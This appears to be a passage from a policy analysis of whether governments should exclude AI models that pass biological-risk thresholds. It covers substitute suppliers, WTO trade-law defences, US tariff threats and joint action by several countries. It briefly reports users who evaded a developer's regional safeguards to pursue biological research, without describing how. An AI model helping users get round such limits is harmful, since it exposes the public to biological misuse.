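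This reply is weaker for defence and for people who need the biological functions, such as vaccine researchers. It also assumes that a comparable model remains available. If the regulator applied the same threshold to every developer and all the leading models crossed it, the country would lose all of them at once, as Leicht fears. A regulator could avoid much of this harm by restricting the dangerous functions before considering whether to exclude the whole model.

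Leicht divides the dangers of depending on imports into rising prices, rationed supply and a complete cut-off. He proposes contracts with several suppliers, secure domestic data centres for the most sensitive uses, and a somewhat weaker allied developer, such as France's Mistral, as a fallback. He regards a complete cut-off as a "nuclear option" that would damage the exporting country's credibility for a long time. The US order of June 2026, which cut off every foreign customer over a reported flaw in one model's safeguards, suggests that a government may take this step for less serious reasons than that term implies. A country that had already arranged substitutes would cope better with both a foreign cut-off and its own exclusion of a model.

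### Trade rules and US pressure

A foreign developer's government can also challenge an exclusion under trade law. The World Trade Organization's agreement on services generally forbids members from treating suppliers from one member country worse than those from another. A member must also treat foreign companies no worse than its own in the sectors it has opened to them, apart from any limits it has listed. A hosted model is probably a service, but it is unclear which sector it belongs to.

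If the EU removed an American model because of its result on a biological test and left a French model with the same result on the market, the United States would have a strong complaint. The EU's best defence would be to apply one published threshold to every developer. Even then, most of the excluded companies would be foreign, and their governments might call the threshold disguised protectionism.

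The closest precedent is Antigua and Barbuda's challenge to US laws that kept foreign betting sites from American customers. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the laws were necessary to protect public morals, but found that the United States had not shown that they applied equally to domestic companies taking bets on horse races.

To defend a biological exclusion, a government could use a similar exception for measures necessary to protect human life or health. The other side would probably argue that blocking a few functions would have been enough, and could add that the ban achieved little because residents could download an open model with the same abilities. Both arguments are reasons to keep restrictions narrow and impose them before an open equivalent exists.

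The agreement also allows a government to take action it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests, but only in certain circumstances, such as war or another "emergency in international relations". In a 2019 dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel ruled that it could check whether such an emergency existed. The United States maintains that each government decides this for itself. A general fear of bioterrorism might not satisfy the panel's test. A separate clause covers action under the United Nations Charter to maintain peace and security. A government could cite the Security Council's Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep biological weapons from terrorists, but this argument has not been tested for an AI model.

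Legal rulings may matter less than retaliation, because the WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered unfair to American companies. That December the US Trade Representative named Mistral among the European companies that could face restrictions in return. Excluding a model could bring similar threats, although these were not about biological risk. Losing access to chips would especially hurt a country that needed them to run a substitute for the excluded model.

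Elcano describes a related American aim of making US AI the global standard and having allies rely on it. A European exclusion would work against that aim even if it treated every developer equally. The EU could answer that the US government itself had restricted Fable and Mythos on security grounds, and had limited foreigners' access to Mythos for longer.

### Several markets acting together

A group of countries can put more pressure on a developer than one can. In the earlier example, a developer would abandon a market worth €500 million to avoid safeguards that cost €1 billion. If three jurisdictions with markets of that size set the same condition, leaving all three would cost €1.5 billion, so the developer would do better to comply. The direct protection also grows. Four jurisdictions that each contained 15% of potential misusers and stopped 80% of them would reduce the total risk by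 48%, even if the developer changed nothing elsewhere.

Mondaq's *Europe's AI Rulebook Is Taking Shape, But The Technology Is Not Waiting* (2026) describes recent action by several governments against an AI assistant that had produced sexualised deepfakes. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily banned it, the EU opened formal proceedings, and French prosecutors searched the platform's Paris office. Each authority used its own powers, so countries with different laws can press a company at the same time without agreeing on a treaty. But the harm in that case was visible to anyone who saw the images, and governments would find it harder to agree about a biological danger known mainly from confidential tests.

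European officials have called for more cooperation on biological risk. After Anthropic reported the five cases of biological research by users who had evaded its regional limits, the Commission's Henna Virkkunen said that "global rules are really needed" and mentioned biological as well as cyber risks, according to Axadle Times. Her reported remarks included no plan for joint exclusions. Leicht recommends that middle powers negotiate jointly, but for access to models.

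Existing arrangements could support a joint rule. The EU already works on AI safety, standards and mutual recognition through partnerships with Canada, South Korea and Singapore, according to Elcano. A small country could also adopt a larger market's decision without negotiating. Siegmann and Anderljung note that New Zealand's regulations incorporate the EU's CE mark for products. If New Zealand likewise required models to pass the EU's biological tests, a developer whose model failed would be excluded from both markets, and New Zealand would not need its own virologists to repeat the work.

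Members of the Australia Group agree on common lists of dangerous pathogens and equipment, and each country applies them through its own export licences. A similar group could agree on biological tests and thresholds for AI models, while each government still decided which models to allow in its market.

Joint action would also make mistakes more harmful, since a flawed test could remove a useful model from a dozen countries instead of one. A group that decided by consensus might also act too slowly, after an open model with equivalent capabilities had already appeared. Countries could reduce both problems by sharing test results as soon as they had them and letting each government decide when to act. They would have less leverage over the developer than with a single joint decision, but one cautious or slow member could not delay the rest.
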